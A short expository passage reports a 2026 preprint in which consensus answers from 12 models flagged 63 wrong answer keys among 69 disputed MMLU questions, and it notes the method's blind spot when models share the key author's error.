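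Those four errors were found because models had solved the questions independently and disagreed with the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes how Liang Yue and Eric Vance used this approach on a larger scale. They gave 12 models 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and examined 69 where the models' shared answer conflicted with the key. The key was wrong in 63 of them. Such flags are very reliable, but the method misses a wrong key when the models make the same mistake as the person who wrote it.
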